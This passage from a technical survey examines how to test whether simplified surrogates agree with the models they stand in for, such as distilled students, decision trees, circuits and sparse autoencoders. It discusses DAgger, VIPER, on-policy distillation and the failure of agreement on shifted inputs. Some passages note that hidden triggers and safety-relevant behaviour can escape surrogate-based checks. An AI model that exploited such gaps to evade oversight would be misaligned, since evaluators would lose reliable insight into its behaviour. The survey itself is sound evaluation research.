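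Sriraman and colleagues also distilled a language model with 1 billion parameters into one with 270 million, on school mathematics problems. Every method that used the student's own states clearly beat behaviour cloning, even without added noise. That fits what Rohatgi and colleagues found about surrogates too small to copy their originals, though one experiment can't show that size was the cause.

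The result also does not carry over to actions that can take any value in a range, such as steering angles. A surrogate will almost never match these exactly, so evaluators have to measure how far its action is from the original's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when both models respond smoothly and the system dampens disturbances on its own. Their proof uses two systems that can't be told apart from the recordings. Each system has its own original model, whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in either system but would not match the recordings, so a surrogate that imitates well risks destabilising the system it is in. In a simulation based on this construction, random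 control inputs eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned surrogates.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that surrogates did better when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. They also proved that ordinary behaviour cloning works if the recorded rollouts cover the possible states widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies and derives bounds that depend little or not at all on rollout length.

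Finally, the 2024 result is stated in rollouts, and a rollout of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 answers from the original, so Li and Zhang counted individual answers. They proved that asking the original about one state from each of the surrogate's rollouts can require fewer answers than behaviour cloning, provided that the original can recover from mistakes with little loss. On several simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps, their method did at least as well as behaviour cloning with half as many answers. This saving matters most to people who pay an expert for each answer, and less to an evaluator who already has the recordings.

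### States missing from the recordings

If the original model is deterministic and always starts from the same state in a predictable environment, every rollout is the same. A thousand recordings then contain the same states as one, and the held-back rollouts duplicate the training ones, so a perfect score shows only that the surrogate has memorised one path. Varying the starting state helps, but each new starting state adds only one path. Similarly, a language model that always takes the likeliest token gives one answer to each prompt, so its recordings contain no state in which it wrote anything else.

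Even if the original model acts somewhat randomly, recordings of it can still miss rare states. If it takes an unusual path once in 10,000 rollouts, a set of 1,000 recorded rollouts will miss that path about 90% of the time. The recordings leave out even more when the model is skilled. For example, a Pong network that rarely lets its paddle get out of position provides few examples of how to get back.

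Rajaraman and colleagues consider all the surrogates that match the original in every recorded state. These surrogates can do anything in other states, and the recordings give no reason to prefer one over another. Suppose the large email model always checks the order number before it discusses a refund, and two small models match it throughout the recordings. On some new email, both small models skip the check. One then corrects the mistake by asking for the number, while the other approves the refund. They score the same on the recordings, which do not show what the large model would have done after skipping the check. A hidden trigger that appears in none of the recorded inputs leaves the same kind of gap. To fill gaps caused by the surrogate's own mistakes, the evaluator can let it act and record what the original would do in the resulting states. The training method DAgger collects its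 data this way.

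## Testing on the states the surrogate visits

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger ("dataset aggregation") in 2011 to teach a surrogate how to act after its own mistakes. An evaluator can use the same procedure to test whether a surrogate can replace its original, by letting the surrogate act and counting how often the original would have acted differently. But the original then has to respond to states it might never have reached itself, and recent work on language models has found that a surrogate and its original can agree closely on text that is plainly wrong.

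### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger works in rounds:

1. Record rollouts of the original and train a first surrogate on them.
2. Run the newest surrogate and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the original what it would do in each of those states, without letting it act.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far and train a new surrogate on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever surrogate does best in a set of trial runs.

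An evaluator needs only steps 2 and 3 to test a finished surrogate. The rollouts should be new, because the surrogate that did best in the trial runs may have done so partly by luck.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and the surrogate was a simple linear formula. Surrogates trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the original was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A surrogate trained on its play often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of what to do next to one. DAgger's surrogates got stuck in the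 same places during training, received the planner's answers there and learned to get out.

Early surrogates can fill the dataset with states that later ones never reach. DAgger therefore allows the rollouts in step 2 to mix the two models. The original chooses each action with probability β, which shrinks from round to round, and the surrogate chooses otherwise. In the Mario game, halving β each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the original acted only in the first round.

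### What the guarantee requires

The previous section's bound of T²e used the error rate on the original's states. Ross and colleagues prove a different bound for the error rate on the surrogate's own states. Let e now be the share of those states on which the two models differ. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost, counting all later steps, if the original takes over immediately afterwards. Then

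extra cost ≤ u·T·e.

To see why, imagine a series of runs in which the surrogate takes the first t steps and the original takes the rest, with t rising from 0 (all original) to T (all surrogate). Going from t − 1 to t changes only which model takes step t. This changes the cost only if the two models differ at that step, which happens with probability e_t on the states the surrogate reaches there, and then by at most u. Adding up the T changes gives at most u·(e₁ + … + e_T) = u·T·e.

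For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 0.3 if u is 3, but 10 if u is 100. u depends on whether the original can recover from the surrogate's mistake. If the small email model only forgets to ask for an order number, the large model could ask for it in the next message, so u is small. If the small model issues a refund that nobody can reverse, the large model can't repair the mistake, and u may be as large as T. The bound is then no better than T²e, so it does not contradict the result of Rajaraman and colleagues that on some tasks every training method fails, including those that query the original.

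The inequality holds however the surrogate was trained, so an evaluator who can measure e and limit u can use it directly. The guarantee for DAgger as a training method requires more conditions. It states that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to u·T, at least one of the surrogates has an extra cost of at most u·T·ε plus a constant, where ε is the average error of the best single surrogate on the states from all the rounds. ε is small only if some surrogate of the chosen type can fit the original on all those states. The training method must also be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed surrogate in hindsight. Common methods achieve this for simple models with suitably curved losses, but this is not assured for decision trees or neural networks. This version of the guarantee also assumes unlimited rollouts in each round. With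 only a few per round, the number of rounds in the proof grows with u²T².

### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although some matter far more than others. When the ball in Pong is far away, the paddle has time to correct a bad move. When the ball is about to pass, a bad move loses the point. VIPER, the tree-building algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, gives each state the weight

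w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taking the minimum over all actions a.

Here V(s) is the total reward the original would receive from s onward, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first took action a and then continued as usual. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples its data so that states appear in proportion to their weights.

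Bastani and colleagues also prove that the sum of V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) over the surrogate's own rollouts is, on average, exactly the reward it loses compared with the original. This expression replaces the worst action in the earlier formula with the one the surrogate takes. In the row game described earlier, the always-left player makes one wrong move, which loses the full reward of T. An evaluator who knows Q can therefore turn a count of disagreements into a measure of lost performance. For a language model, Q is usually unknown, and estimating it requires letting the original continue many times from each alternative action.

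The weights made the trees much smaller. In Atari Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a 769-node tree, while unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. But VIPER's trees are smaller partly because the method allows disagreements that barely reduce the reward, so a tree that plays as well as the network may describe the network's ordinary moves poorly. The weights also depend entirely on the task's reward. If the reward for the email model measured only customer satisfaction, giving out another customer's account details might not lower it, and a tree fitted with these weights could fail to match the model in the states where that happens.

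Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees because an automated solver can check them quickly. What they proved varied from game to game:

- In the simplified Pong, the solver first found the oscillating paddle described earlier. The researchers fixed it in two separate ways, by adding a rule at the top of the tree and by lengthening the paddle. With either fix, the solver proved that the tree never loses from a stated range of starting positions and speeds.
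- In a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, the solver proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.
- For Atari Pong, the researchers had no equations describing the game, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They measured only how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different move, at five random states.

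None of these proofs covers the original network. A proof about a tree applies throughout a region of states, but the evidence that the tree agrees with the network comes only from the states in VIPER's rollouts. In the simplified Pong game, for example, the tree had a fault that the network lacked, and the reverse could also happen. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way of knowing whether their network had other faults. Adding a rule to the tree repaired only the tree. In another version of the pole game, neither the tree nor the network was stable, despite the tree's perfect score, so the researchers fitted a new tree to a different controller and proved that tree stable. Repairing or replacing the tree is fine for someone who will use it in place of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended, but not for someone who will keep using the network.

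Testing on more of the surrogate's rollouts may not close this gap. Suppose the large email model sometimes looks up another customer's record and then quotes from it. If the small model never makes that lookup, its rollouts never reach the state where the large model would quote from the record. The two models could then agree on every state the small model visits.

### An early comparison of training states

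In *Distilling Policy Distillation*, Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) tested how the source of a surrogate's training states affects its agreement with the original on other states. They generated 1,000 worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid with walls, rewards and exits in random places, and trained an original model for each. They then trained surrogates on states from the original's rollouts, the surrogate's own rollouts, or rollouts of random moves, and measured how far each surrogate diverged from the original on each kind of rollout.

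| Rollouts used to score agreement | Best rollouts to train on |
|---|---|
| The original's | The original's |
| The surrogate's | The surrogate's |
| Random | Random, but learning was extremely slow |

Training on the surrogate's states gave better agreement than training on the original's states everywhere except on the original's own rollouts. Surrogates trained on their own states also matched the original's reward in about a third as many steps as those trained on the original's rollouts, and about a tenth as many as those trained on random rollouts. The advantage in agreement shrank when the original acted more randomly, because the original then visited more of the grid.

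These surrogates stored a separate choice for every grid square, so each could have copied its original exactly. The experiment measured which states a surrogate learns first, and did not test what happens when it is too small to learn them all. Czarnecki and colleagues left neural networks to later work.

### On-policy distillation of language models

On-policy distillation is the equivalent of DAgger for language models. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. Song and Zheng trace the motivation to DAgger and describe two influential early versions, MiniLLM and GKD. According to *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), on-policy distillation has become a standard part of training for open-weight models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

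Song and Zheng write the quantity that training reduces as an average over states,

E[w(s)·D(q(s), π(s))], with states s drawn from a distribution d.

Here q(s) and π(s) are the teacher's and student's probabilities, D is a divergence such as KL, and w(s) is an optional weight. An agreement test can compute the same average without training on it. Evaluators who use a weight should report it along with d and D.

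DAgger's guarantee is useful only if the original can recover from the surrogate's mistakes, and language models often can't. Zhang and colleagues' teacher solved far fewer problems when it had to continue its student's solutions. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to competition mathematics problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them, varying the length of the student's part. The longer that part was, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less probability it gave to its most likely next token. That probability stayed much higher when the teacher continued its own text, so length alone did not explain the drop. The student's results improved as the limit on training rollouts rose from about 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000.

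### Agreement on bad text

At each position, the teacher predicts what follows the text so far, whether or not that text is correct. Suppose the student computes 17 × 6 as 112 instead of 102, then writes "adding 8 gives". Both models will probably continue with 120, so their predictions will match even though the answer is wrong.

Repetition is an extreme case. Yu and colleagues found students repeating one sentence, such as "I hope it is correct", which appeared 149 times in a single answer. In another answer, which repeated "You are a helpful assistant", the student and teacher eventually had the same most likely next token at every position, and the median KL divergence fell to 0.0004. When the researchers built texts with different numbers of repetitions, sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence by a factor of 63 and made the teacher more certain of what came next. When the teacher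 took over from loops that students had written, it continued them in 93% of cases. On a fixed set of prompts, on-policy distillation raised the share of repetitive answers from 16.8% to 48.4%.

Training may encourage this because a student can reduce its measured disagreement either by copying the teacher better or by moving to states where the two already agree. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the usual update, which ignores the student's influence on the states it reaches, does not follow the gradient of any loss and can cycle forever when combined with task rewards. One of their corrections restores convergence by explicitly rewarding the student for moving to states where it agrees with the teacher. Yu and colleagues used a version without that reward and still saw loops increase. They suspect that the student's influence on the teacher's predictions is responsible, but they have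 not established how.

In *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) measured how much student-teacher agreement occurs in wrong answers. An 8-billion-parameter student wrote 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher scored every token. Ma counted a token as agreement if the teacher's probability for it was between about 0.55 and 1.65 times the student's.

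| Share of all tokens | In right answers | In wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The models agree | 24.58% | 67.84% |
| The models differ | 1.61% | 5.96% |

Tokens in wrong answers on which the models agreed thus made up 67.84% of all tokens, and 67.68% for a second pair of models. Much of this reflects how often the student failed. It answered only 36.23% of the problems correctly, and its wrong answers were on average 60% longer than its right ones, so 73.8% of all tokens came from wrong answers. The models agreed on about 94% of the tokens in right answers and 92% of those in wrong answers, so token agreement gave almost no indication of whether an answer was right.

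Some of this agreement is expected, because a wrong answer may contain many correct steps before its first error. The teacher also got only 38.15% of its own attempts right, so a faithful copy should fail on some problems too. To reduce the effect of the teacher's own failures, Ma repeated the test on 1,033 problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts. The student answered 86.91% correctly, and tokens in wrong answers on which the models agreed fell to 14.76% of all tokens. Within wrong answers, though, the models still agreed on about 93% of tokens. Although the teacher could solve these problems reliably, its token probabilities rarely identified the student's failed attempts.

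In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for long stretches in which the divergence stays low. They examined 100 student rollouts from early in training and 100 from near the end, and over 60% had at least one such stretch. That figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because it depends on the threshold for low divergence. In their main setting, the threshold is the 70th percentile of the lowest values that recent rollouts reached, so about 70% of rollouts should dip below it at least briefly. Low divergence can also mean that the student is doing well. Their training experiment is better evidence that many of these stretches are harmful or useless. They trained students only on the text before the first long stretch, then tried adding that stretch or the text after it. Either addition lowered accuracy on a standard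 set of mathematics problems, and adding the later text lowered it more.

### Changing what the student trains on

Xin and colleagues' remedy is to stop a rollout when the low-divergence stretch begins. Their method averages the divergence over a sliding window of 64 tokens, waits for four consecutive windows below the threshold, and discards everything from the start of the first of those windows. This raised average accuracy over two students only slightly, from 30.27% to 31.08%, but it shortened rollouts by 59.73% and cut training time by more than half. Stopping at random points gave an average of about 30.2%, so the choice of stopping point mattered, although random stopping achieved most of the gain for the smaller student.

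Yu and colleagues' method, TIDE, instead trains only where the models differ substantially. Where the student sampled a token that has very low probability under the teacher, TIDE lowers the student's probability for that token, capping the correction so that a few extreme cases can't dominate training. Where the student gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, TIDE trains directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. The student would seldom sample the neglected tokens on its own, because it gave them a median probability of about 0.0002.

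TIDE helped more when the student's and teacher's predictions initially overlapped little. In that case, standard on-policy distillation left accuracy at 6.9%, the same as before training, and TIDE raised it to 20.3%. The share of answers with no properly marked final result fell from 65.5% to 5.4%. However, much of the gain came from avoiding a collapse that other methods also avoid, since another recent distillation method reached 18.3% and reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 16.3%. With a better-matched pair, TIDE improved accuracy only from 45.7% to 46.7%.

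Liu and colleagues try to keep the student in states where the teacher is still confident. At positions where the student is unsure, their method takes the student's most likely tokens and checks how confident the teacher would be about the token after each one. It rewards the choices that leave the teacher most confident. With a 7-billion-parameter student, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.57 percentage points over six mathematics and coding tests. The gain reached 4.92 points on one mathematics test with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues found that repetition also makes a teacher confident, so in some states this reward could favour repetitive text.

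Ma tried using the final outcome as well as token agreement. One group of students trained on all their answers, another ignored the wrong ones, and a third also learned to prefer their right answers to their wrong answers on the same problem. After training, agreement on wrong answers made up 28.29%, 27.48% and 33.36% of tokens respectively. The third group had the highest final accuracy, 76.95% against 76.17% for the first, but each group had only two runs. Ma argues that no rule based only on these two signals can find the error in a failed answer, because a correct step before the error and a useless one after it can both show close agreement and the same wrong outcome.

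### Mixing the two models' rollouts

Another remedy lets the teacher write part of the text. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpolated Policy Distillation*, draw each token from

m(v) = (1 − γ)·π(v) + γ·q(v),

where π(v) and q(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v. This is the same as letting the teacher choose each token with probability γ, so it has the same form as DAgger's mixed rollouts, although Shi and colleagues normally keep γ fixed at 0.1.

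Consulting the teacher separately for every token would be slow, so Shi and colleagues have the student draft several tokens, which the teacher checks in one pass. The procedure keeps a drafted token v with probability min(1, 1 − γ + γ·q(v)/π(v)). If it rejects the token, it substitutes one to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and the student resumes drafting from there. The resulting text follows the mixture distribution exactly. The chance of a substitution at any position is γ times the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions. If that distance is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, the procedure replaces about 2% of tokens.

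| Student | On-policy distillation | Mixed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, little prior training in reasoning | 27.83% | 38.47% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, little prior training in reasoning | 14.71% | 16.64% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, extensive prior training in reasoning | 41.37% | 42.18% |

The percentages are average accuracies on mathematics problems, but the rows use different sets of problems, so only differences within a row are meaningful. The smallest student gained 10.64 percentage points and the best-prepared one only 0.81, which suggests that mixing mainly helps students whose own rollouts often go wrong. In a separate experiment with the smallest student, Shi and colleagues kept the usual training objective and changed only the rollouts. This produced most of the gain, so the improvement came mainly from the states. Accuracy was highest at γ = 0.1 and generally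 fell as γ increased, although training on rollouts written entirely by the teacher still gave higher accuracy than training on the student's own.

Earlier methods used fixed rules to decide when the teacher should step in. SKD replaces the student's token whenever it is not among the teacher's most likely choices. It barely helped the smallest student, which reached 28.30%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 12.08%, worse than with standard on-policy distillation. Relay-OPD lets the teacher write for a while when the student seems to have failed. With its own recommended settings, the two students reached 36.96% and 15.67%, close to Shi and colleagues' results, but training collapsed under the settings they used for their own method.

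Mixed rollouts are useful for training but should not replace the surrogate's own rollouts in a test. If each token has a 2% chance of coming from the original model instead of the surrogate, the surrogate would write only about 13% of 100-token texts entirely by itself, and fewer than one in 20,000 texts of 500 tokens. A surrogate that agreed well with its original on mixed texts might still go badly wrong on its own, because the original would have corrected many of its mistakes before they led to others.

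### Checking whether the agreement means anything

An evaluator who can grade outcomes should report agreement separately for successful and failed rollouts. If the two rates are nearly equal, as in Ma's data, high agreement is no evidence that the surrogate performs the task well. Reporting how many rollouts contain loops also helps, since a long loop adds hundreds of easy matches to the average.

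The evaluator should compare the models' probabilities for every token, or at least for the original's most likely tokens as well as the ones the surrogate wrote. A test limited to the tokens the surrogate wrote will rarely detect things the surrogate has stopped doing. Yu and colleagues calculated that 95.5% of the neglected tokens in their study had less than a 1% chance of appearing in any of four rollouts.

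A more direct check is to let the original take over at several points in the surrogate's rollout and see what outcome it reaches. Ma lists this as a way to find out when an answer became unrecoverable, but doesn't test it. It takes more computation, because the original has to write whole continuations instead of scoring existing text. In the email example, the evaluator could give the large model a reply in which the small one has wrongly promised a refund. If the large model corrects the promise, then the small model's failure to do so is a real disagreement, which a high average over individual tokens could hide. If the large model carries on as though the refund were due, the two will agree on the rest of the email, but this doesn't show that the large model would have made the promise itself. To find that out, the evaluator has to give it the customer's original message and let it write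 the whole reply.

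## Testing on inputs unlike those the surrogate was fitted to

Rollouts from either model depend on the inputs that start them. If every email in a test is in English, the results don't show how the two models compare when a customer writes in French. The density-ratio bound doesn't apply to French emails, because they had zero probability in the test, so an evaluator who expects them has to test some.

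### Changing one thing at a time

A shifted test set is easiest to interpret when it differs from the fitting data in one known respect. Translating the English emails into French changes only the language, so a fall in agreement must come from the language or from the translation. Real emails from French customers might also concern different products and complaints. Researchers have tested surrogates on several kinds of shift:

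| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Structure | Brackets that open and close in an order absent from the fitting data |
| Depth | Brackets nested more deeply than any in the fitting data |
| Language | JavaScript functions, after fitting on Java |
| Range of a variable | Homes in the lowest tenth by income, after fitting on the middle 80% |
| Combination | Two concepts that never occur together in the fitting data |

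Test inputs chosen to differ from the fitting data in one way can also differ in another without the tester noticing. Friedman and colleagues wanted to compare familiar bracket structures with new ones, but their familiar examples had at most 30 symbols because long structures almost never occur twice by chance. They split the new structures at 32 symbols so they could compare short examples with short ones. They also chose distribution shifts that they expected the original model to handle at least partly.

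### How a simplification loses what it needs elsewhere

Many simplifications keep whatever varies most in a sample of a network's internal values and drop the rest. Suppose a network compares two positions in a text by giving each a pair of numbers, multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together and adding the results. Throughout the sample, the second numbers lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so dropping them changes the total by at most 0.01. If both second numbers are 3 on a new input, the simplified network leaves 9 out of the total. Testing on more inputs like the sample can't reveal this problem, because the dropped numbers are close to zero on all of them.

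Singular value decomposition, a common tool for simplifying a network's states, finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the sampled states' total squared length lies along each. Keeping the first k directions gives the smallest squared error possible with k directions, but only on the sample. Adding more varied inputs to the sample may help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a simplification could still drop a feature the network needs for new cases if the network represents it weakly.

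### Simplified attention on bracket languages

To test this, Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on strings of balanced brackets such as ([]{}). The language had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and the training set had 200,000 strings. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The researchers scored predictions only for closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their matching opening brackets.

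Each model had two layers, and its method resembled a human-written algorithm for the task. The first layer estimates the nesting depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer uses the depth to find the matching bracket through attention. Each position has a query vector, each position it can look back to has a key vector, and the keys that best match the query receive the most weight.

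The researchers simplified the second layer's attention in three ways and left the rest of the network unchanged:

- **Projection** keeps only a few directions of the 32-dimensional keys and queries, chosen by singular value decomposition on 1,000 training strings.
- **Clustering** sorts the keys and queries from those strings into groups, then replaces every new vector with the centre of the nearest group.
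- **One-hot attention** gives all the weight to the best-matching position instead of spreading it. It needs no sample of data.

| Test strings | What is new | Original's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | The types of bracket | 100% |
| New structures | The order of opening and closing | Almost 100% |
| Greater depth | Nesting deeper than 10 | About 75% |

With only four dimensions, the projected model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar structures, but it often differed on new ones. Simplifying the model by clustering produced the same pattern. The original was almost always right on new structures, so most of these differences were mistakes by the simplified model. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalized.

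When the simplified model made mistakes on new structures, it usually attended to a position an even number of places from the right one. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of symbols between them, so whether a depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the keys and queries. The projection seems to have kept this feature but blurred the finer differences between depths. On deeper strings, an eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. In plots, the new depths lay close together along the main directions, so the original may separate them along directions that the projection dropped. The researchers did not test this explanation.

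One-hot attention matched the original closely on new structures but not on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. At these depths, the original sometimes gives the most weight to the right bracket but also gives some to others, which can lead to a wrong prediction. One-hot attention ignores the others, so it overstates what the original can do. In a safety test, this kind of error could give false reassurance. The result also shows that a surrogate can match its original under one kind of shift but not another, even when its designers used no data sample to build it.

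### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then simplified one attention head (a unit that does its own matching of queries and keys) at a time. Among characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement did not visibly drop on more deeply nested Java. The researchers suggest that the surrounding text in human-written code gives other clues to which bracket comes next.

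In unfamiliar languages, agreement dropped more for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and keywords. The worst case was a head that seems to copy repeated words by finding an earlier occurrence and predicting what followed it. Reducing this head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

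In another test, models translated commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. Agreement was no worse on new combinations with the verb "jump", which the models had seen only by itself, and slightly worse on longer sequences. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't always reveal a simplification's errors. These were all small models, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences.

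### Fidelity to a model and accuracy about the world

Eshbaugh's housing experiment shows how differently fidelity and accuracy can change under a shift. His fidelity score is

1 − mean[(f − g)²] / variance(f),

where f is the network's predicted price and g the linear surrogate's. The last column of the table compares the two models' errors in predicting actual prices (root-mean-square errors, so larger is worse).

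| Homes by income | Fidelity | Surrogate's error minus network's |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.289 | +0.128 |
| Middle 80% (used for fitting) | About 0.65 | +0.199 |
| Highest tenth | About 0.65 | −0.086 |

Fidelity was lowest for the lowest-income homes, yet the surrogate lost less accuracy there than in the middle range. To see how the surrogate could beat the network on the highest-income homes, write its error for a home with actual price y as

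y − g = (y − f) + (f − g).

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

mean(y − g)² = mean(y − f)² + mean(f − g)² + 2·mean[(y − f)(f − g)].

The left side is the surrogate's squared error, and the first term on the right is the network's. The second term measures how far apart the two models are, and it is the only one that reduces the fidelity score. The last term is negative when the surrogate tends to differ from the network in the direction of the true price. For example, if a home's price is 5, the network predicts 7 and the surrogate predicts 6, the equation is 1 = 4 + 1 − 4. Among the highest-income homes, the last term must have outweighed the second. A straight line could easily have this effect if the network's predictions were very inaccurate outside the range it was trained on.

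The score of 0.289 for the lowest-income homes could be low because the network's behaviour is highly nonlinear there, as Eshbaugh interprets it, or because the network's predictions are close together, as they may be for homes with similar incomes. The formula divides by the variance of those predictions, so the score falls when they vary less. Reporting the average difference in price as well would separate the two explanations.

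### Replacement models built from features

Ameisen and colleagues trained the features of their replacement model on the original network's internal values. When the replacement runs by itself, its later layers receive values that earlier layers have distorted. Errors therefore build up from layer to layer, much as a cloned surrogate's do from step to step.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models agree on other prompts. In one example, the model refused a user's request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. The analysis of the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers could not tell from the features what had led to the refusal. They say this may not be surprising for such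 an unusual prompt. They also warn that even a replacement with no error on its training data might compute a different function from the original and fail on unfamiliar inputs.

One check is to change a feature's value in both models and compare the effects. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a replacement should respond to these changes in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but differed much more after several layers. A replacement may also reach the same answers through different calculations. In a small logical model with known workings, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that this type of replacement could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations.

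Sparse autoencoders, a related tool, represent a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and the fitting data affect which features they learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, one standard type explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, while another type recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were more common than others, every type recovered almost none except the most common.

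This bias could hide behaviour that matters for safety. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that autoencoders fitted to general text lack features for refusing requests, while those fitted to chat data have them. Training data that cover every concept may still not be enough. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data pair the second of three concepts with each of the others but never pair the first with the third. An autoencoder failed to reconstruct the missing pair even when the researchers gave it the correct concept values during training. A slower method that searches for the best combination of features separately for each input succeeded.

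*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) fitted autoencoders to text that the language model itself had written without a prompt. These varied less in quality across five collections of text than autoencoders fitted to web pages did. The researchers also compared pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. For one model without instruction training, a pair fitted to the model's own text shared 29% of its features, compared with 13% for a pair fitted to a set of instructions. Pairs fitted to web text shared about as many features as pairs fitted to the model's own text, or slightly more. Text written without a prompt also probably contains few examples of behaviour that only unusual prompts bring out.

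Other researchers have tested whether classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features work on shifted inputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used eight shifted test sets, with changes such as a different language, altered names, and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Classifiers built on autoencoder features often did worse than those built on the network's own values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that show whether a question can be answered from a given text, and found that their accuracy varied greatly between unfamiliar datasets. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that autoencoder features did better than the original values on shifted images for most of the networks tested. None of these tests directly measures whether the surrogate agrees with the original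 model, because a feature can help classify inputs without reproducing what the original does with them.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that the number of different features in use rose almost in proportion to the rate of typing errors added to text. An evaluator could therefore compare the two models on inputs that activate unusually many features, though the experiment did not test whether the number of active features predicts disagreement.

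### Circuits on variants of the same task

A circuit can also fail on a new version of the task it was meant to explain. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, scored circuits by

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)).

m is how much higher a model rates the right answer than a chosen wrong one, and "nothing" means the model with the whole circuit disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit's average m matches the full model's. The experiments used four simple tasks, such as adding numbers or remembering which object is in which box, and varied their wording, complexity or subject matter. For each of 136 pairs of variants, a circuit found on one variant was tested on the other, in both directions.

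Both circuits carried over in only 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In one of the three language models, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. But both circuits carried over in all nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence. In one arithmetic example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for adding three, so fitting to the harder version may sometimes help.

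Fitting on a mixture of tasks can restore agreement. A circuit found on addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and one found on the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the specialised circuits scored on their own tasks. But it combined parts of two separate mechanisms, so its high scores did not mean that the model handles both tasks in the same way. Rai and colleagues also note that averaging over the fitting data may only partly recover a mechanism that the model uses on few examples. A circuit could therefore miss part of the mechanism behind a hidden trigger even if the fitting data contained some instances of the trigger. Their scores are also averages over prompts, so a circuit can score well overall and still fail badly on a few prompts.

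*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Disabling a circuit found on one set of questions greatly reduced accuracy on three other sets, and by more than disabling a random circuit did. This is good evidence that the model uses the circuit on those questions too, but it doesn't show that the circuit alone would give the model's answers.

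*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make circuits depend less on the examples used to find them. The method repeats the search on 1,000 random subsets of the data and keeps only the parts that almost every search included. With the paper's usual settings for images, this guarantees with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example in the data would not change which parts are in the circuit. It does not guarantee that the circuit agrees with the network on new inputs.

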